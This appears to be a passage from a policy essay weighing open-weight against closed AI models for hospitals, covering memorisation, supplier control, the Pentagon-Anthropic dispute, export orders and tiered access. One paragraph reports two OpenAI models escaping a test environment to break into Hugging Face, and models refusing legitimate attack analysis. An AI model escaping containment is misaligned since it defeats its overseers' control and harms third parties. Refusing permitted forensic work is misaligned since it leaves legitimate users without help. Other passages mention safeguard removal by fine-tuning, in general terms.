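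These results are compatible with NYU's. Where the developers of the medical models disclosed their training data, it was mostly public material, such as research articles and clinical guidelines. The general models had probably trained on much of it already. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that a model trained on research articles did not beat much smaller ones trained on clinical notes. A hospital's own notes seem to add something that more public medical text does not. The medical models in Jeong's comparison also show that having a model's weights does not guarantee that a developer can improve it.

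Customers can also improve closed models with their own examples. *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the score of Nova Micro, a small closed model, from 41.4% to about 97%, without the customer needing to hold the weights. Amazon chose the task for a demonstration, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a hospital would see.

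Training a model to write the hospital's summaries may not be worth the effort. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* compared physicians' summaries of hospital stays with those of a language model built into the electronic record system. The model's summaries needed less editing to approach a set standard and were at least as complete and concise, but they contained more confabulations (invented details). A hospital that already has such a tool would need evidence that its own fine-tuned model produces fewer of them.

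Open weights matter more directly for smaller languages. AI Singapore, a national research program, makes the SEA-LION models for Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other Southeast Asian languages. For several versions, it continued training open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on text in those languages and published the results. It needed the right to modify and redistribute a strong model, rather than secrecy, so that a Thai ministry or an Indonesian startup could download the result. Amazon's Forge might handle the training, but AI Singapore could not then publish the weights. This case also depends on future releases, since each stronger base model gives the program a better starting point.

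### The costs of a tuned model

Fine-tuned models can memorize patient data. Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, especially text that appeared many times, and fine-tuning often repeats a small set of records several times. Someone who types the beginning of an unusual case might get the rest of it back, including the patient's name. NYU included the text of its notes in the training data "as-is," and Jiang and colleagues report no test of whether Lang1 can reproduce them.

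The hospital should therefore guard its tuned weights as carefully as the records, even if they are only a half-gigabyte correction. It can reduce the risk by removing names and dates from the records, making fewer training passes over the data, and testing whether known passages can be extracted before doctors start using the model. It can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the weights but usually makes the model less accurate. If a supplier does the fine-tuning, any memorized details stay on the supplier's servers for as long as the tuned model exists, even if the supplier doesn't retain daily requests.

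Memorization also makes it harder for hospitals to share fine-tuned models. When Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, the version fine-tuned on NYU's notes scored within 0.4 to 1.8 points of the version fine-tuned on the Boston hospital's notes. A small hospital might get most of the benefit of fine-tuning by using a large hospital's model, without collecting any examples of its own, but the large hospital would have to be confident that the model would not reveal its patients' histories.

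Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards a developer trained into a model, even when the training examples are harmless. A hospital running the model locally has no outside check like the automated abuse detection described in AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

Finally, the hospital has to repeat the work. The correction BA only works with the W it was trained for, so moving to a better base model means training again. Patients and paperwork also change, and Lang1's scores fell as the test notes came from later years. The hospital can reuse its examples and tests, so they are safer to put effort into than any one tuned model. With open weights, it can run those tests on a new model and switch only if the results improve. A customer of a closed service has to switch by the supplier's deadline and may not yet be able to fine-tune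 the replacement, as happened to the Gemini customer.

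## Keeping control of the model, and the case for tiered access

Besides retiring a model, a supplier can change its version, price or permitted uses, or cut off access, as Stability AI warned in 2024. A good contract limits these risks. A large hospital group, for example, might get a fixed version, a price cap and a year's notice of any shutdown. But contracts expire, and a government can override them before they do. A downloaded model stays the same, though it gradually falls behind newer ones.

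Suppliers also restrict uses through a model's safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate work. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the break-in with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated reverse-engineering an attack like launching one. Hugging Face made progress after switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A hospital toxicologist asking about poisons could run into the same problem. The supplier could relax the safeguards for trusted customers, but the toxicologist would have to wait for its approval.

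### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest dispute over permitted uses involved the US military. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

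Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

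Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accused the government of punishing it for its views. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the grounds that the law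 does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

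If a customer as powerful as the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop its restrictions, a hospital is unlikely to do better with a supplier. Had the Pentagon been using downloaded weights, it would not have had to negotiate with a supplier during an operation. A developer can write restrictions into an open model's license, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's license prohibited military use of its models and that the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Readers who think Anthropic was right to refuse will see this as a drawback of open weights.

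The dispute also shows that open weights protect an institution much less from its own government than from its supplier or foreign governments. The offices that relied on Claude had to stop using it because their own department ordered them to, not because Anthropic cut them off. The department could have given the same order about a downloaded model.

### The June 2026 export order

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States," as The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reported. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic withdraws top AI models after US security objections*. Anthropic believed the government had acted after discovering that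 users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's other models kept working, but the company said it had to block these two for everyone to be sure of complying.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among the customers that lost access, while two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept an early preview version, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" US organizations use Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It then lifted the controls, and access began returning on July 1, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

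A French hospital using Fable 5 would therefore have lost it for almost three weeks. It could have switched to an older Claude model, but to do so safely, it would have needed to test that model on its own records beforehand. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) recommends that governments prepare in this way, by using several suppliers and making systems portable, without trying to control every layer of the technology. This approach is cheaper than running everything in-house and is probably enough for most hospitals.

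But a second American supplier gives less protection against an American order. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A modest open-weight model on the hospital's own server would be a better backup, even if doctors preferred the closed model when it was available. Air-gapped Gemini would probably keep running too, because Google cannot switch it off remotely, but an export order could make it illegal for Google to supply updates or repairs.

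### Privacy and monitoring

The case for restricting the most dangerous weights is that open models give attackers the same independence that protects the hospital. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

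OpenAI also warned that users who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards. It therefore wanted developers to test whether malicious fine-tuning could make a model more dangerous before releasing it. Testing matters more for open models because developers cannot recall the copies if they discover a danger after publication.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, favored firmer restrictions. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

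OpenAI didn't go that far. It supported both open and API releases and said that even its most capable models at the time were not especially risky. It wanted developers to assess models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether open or closed, and thought cheaper models should be exempt. It also expected today's most advanced capabilities to spread eventually, so it wanted society to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. On that view, withholding weights mainly gives society time to build such defenses.

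OpenAI sells API access, so it benefits from this argument. But its concrete example of the hackers exposes a real conflict. Local hosting keeps a hospital's patient records private because no outsider can see the prompts, and it hides a hacker's prompts for the same reason. A public release cannot give the hospital this privacy while denying it to the hacker, because both download the same file.

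Air-gapped closed models share part of this problem, because Google cannot read what an air-gapped customer types into Gemini and so cannot watch for misuse. But Google knows who has the machine, and it can refuse to supply a suspicious buyer or withhold new versions. The customer also cannot easily copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Vetting the customer therefore replaces some of the monitoring. It does little about a dishonest employee at a respectable hospital, so the hospital would have to keep and review its own logs.

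Guarding the weights matters because a single leak can have the same effect as publishing them. According to CNAS (2024), closed-model companies spend large sums on preventing theft because nobody can monitor a model running on someone else's hardware.

Suppose, for illustration, that each organization holding a copyable set of weights has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% if 100 organizations have a copy, and over 99% if 5,000 do. A developer could therefore give weights to a few national laboratories and reasonably hope to contain them, but to serve thousands of hospitals it would need to lock the weights with confidential computing, as Google does with Gemini.

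### Proposals for tiered access

Researchers had proposed alternatives to full publication before the NTIA consultation. In a 2022 paper on structured access, Toby Shevlane argued that developers should let people use powerful models through controlled interactions, without handing over the models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of publishing some future models might outweigh the benefits, in which case developers should share them in other ways, at least at first.

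Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, developed this into a system of tiers. Developers would test each model against agreed safety thresholds and still publish the weights of most models. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let approved researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not expose the weights.

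The download tier would meet the hospital's needs if clinical institutions qualified, but Özcan and colleagues designed it for researchers. The sandbox might not help unless it ran on the hospital's premises, because the hospital would otherwise have to send its records elsewhere. A closed model on locked hardware is in effect an on-premises sandbox, so private deployment may be the most practical form of tiered access for hospitals.

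The proposal also needs common standards that do not yet exist. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. A careful developer achieves little by restricting its own model if a competitor publishes an equivalent. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan acknowledges that applying the rules for medical databases to AI "would require careful new design."

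Developers could also try to make the weights themselves safer by removing dangerous knowledge before release, or by training the model so that its safeguards are harder to strip out. A hospital that summarizes heart patients' records does not need a model that knows how to make a pathogen. If these methods worked reliably, the loss of monitoring would matter much less, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as early-stage.

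### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on July 27, 2026, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with that month's industry letter that open weights give customers greater control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

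Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as intended. He also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips going to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic had not signed the industry letter, although its rivals Google and OpenAI eventually did. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

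That overstates what Amodei proposed, but his post does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. A closed model with the same dangerous abilities might pass because its developer can monitor customers and block harmful requests. Neither protection is reliable for an open model. The same test could therefore stop more open releases than closed ones, even if regulators applied it fairly. The effect on hospitals would depend on where regulators set the threshold for "sufficiently capable."

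### Would restrictions spare the models hospitals use?

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a high threshold would exempt hospitals' models. NYU's one-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier, as are the models most hospitals could afford to run.

Recent estimates suggest that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the lag is four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cites an average lag of about three months on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch had put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Withers expected that the gap might widen, but so far it has not.

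Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made the small gap a political issue. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, and released its weights on July 27, and places it within one generation of the leading US models. Axios reported that it approached their performance at a fraction of the cost. Its debut prompted the industry letter.

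K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to theCUBE Research, so few hospitals could afford the hardware to run it. If models of that class were restricted, most hospitals could keep running everything they run now. The gap between open and closed models is also small, so a hospital that uses an open model is only a few months behind.

The reply is weaker for future models. Developers keep fitting more ability into fewer parameters, so under a fixed threshold, a model that a hospital could run on one or two chips might eventually need approval. Developers also use large models to train small ones, so if nobody could publish a successor to K3, the small models that hospitals use would probably improve more slowly. Regulators could reduce both problems by testing for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because medical summaries do not depend on those abilities.

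A ban based on a model's origin would apply to hospitals too. In his post, Amodei referred to reports that US officials were considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would cover K3, but also a small Qwen model that a clinic had tuned for billing codes. Criminals could keep using copies they had downloaded, and Amodei objected that the ban would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

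*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Much depends on whom the ban targets. The US government can stop American developers from publishing weights and American hospitals from using them, but it cannot delete copies on private machines or in other countries. A French hospital could ignore an American ban on using Chinese models. If the US banned publication instead, the hospital would lose access to all future American open models, and France would have no say in the decision.

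### Who decides who gets access

Under tiered access, developers and governments decide who can use each powerful model. The events of June 2026 offer a rough preview. When the US government reopened access to Mythos 5, it did so for trusted American organizations, including many Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI shared details of its vetted GPT-5.6 partners with the authorities. A small clinic would have had little chance of being included in either group, and ENISA's public role in cybersecurity had not protected the agency's access.

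These were emergency measures for models with unusual hacking abilities, and the government lifted the export controls within three weeks. A permanent system could do better by accepting any licensed hospital, setting deadlines for decisions and allowing appeals. It could also let foreign health ministries vouch for their own hospitals. But foreign hospitals would still need the US government's consent to use American models, and a future administration could withdraw it.

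Excluded institutions could turn to foreign models. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council, and President Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI to other countries. Restrictions on American developers could make hospitals rely more on Chinese models without keeping powerful weights off the internet. This is a serious objection to the US acting alone. Amodei accepts part of it, saying that mandatory testing would be effective only if it were global and included China.

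China may not keep supplying open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts access through an API. If the final rules prevent companies from publishing such models, a foreign hospital could keep the Chinese weights it had already downloaded, but it might have to send its records to a Chinese company's servers to use a newer restricted model.
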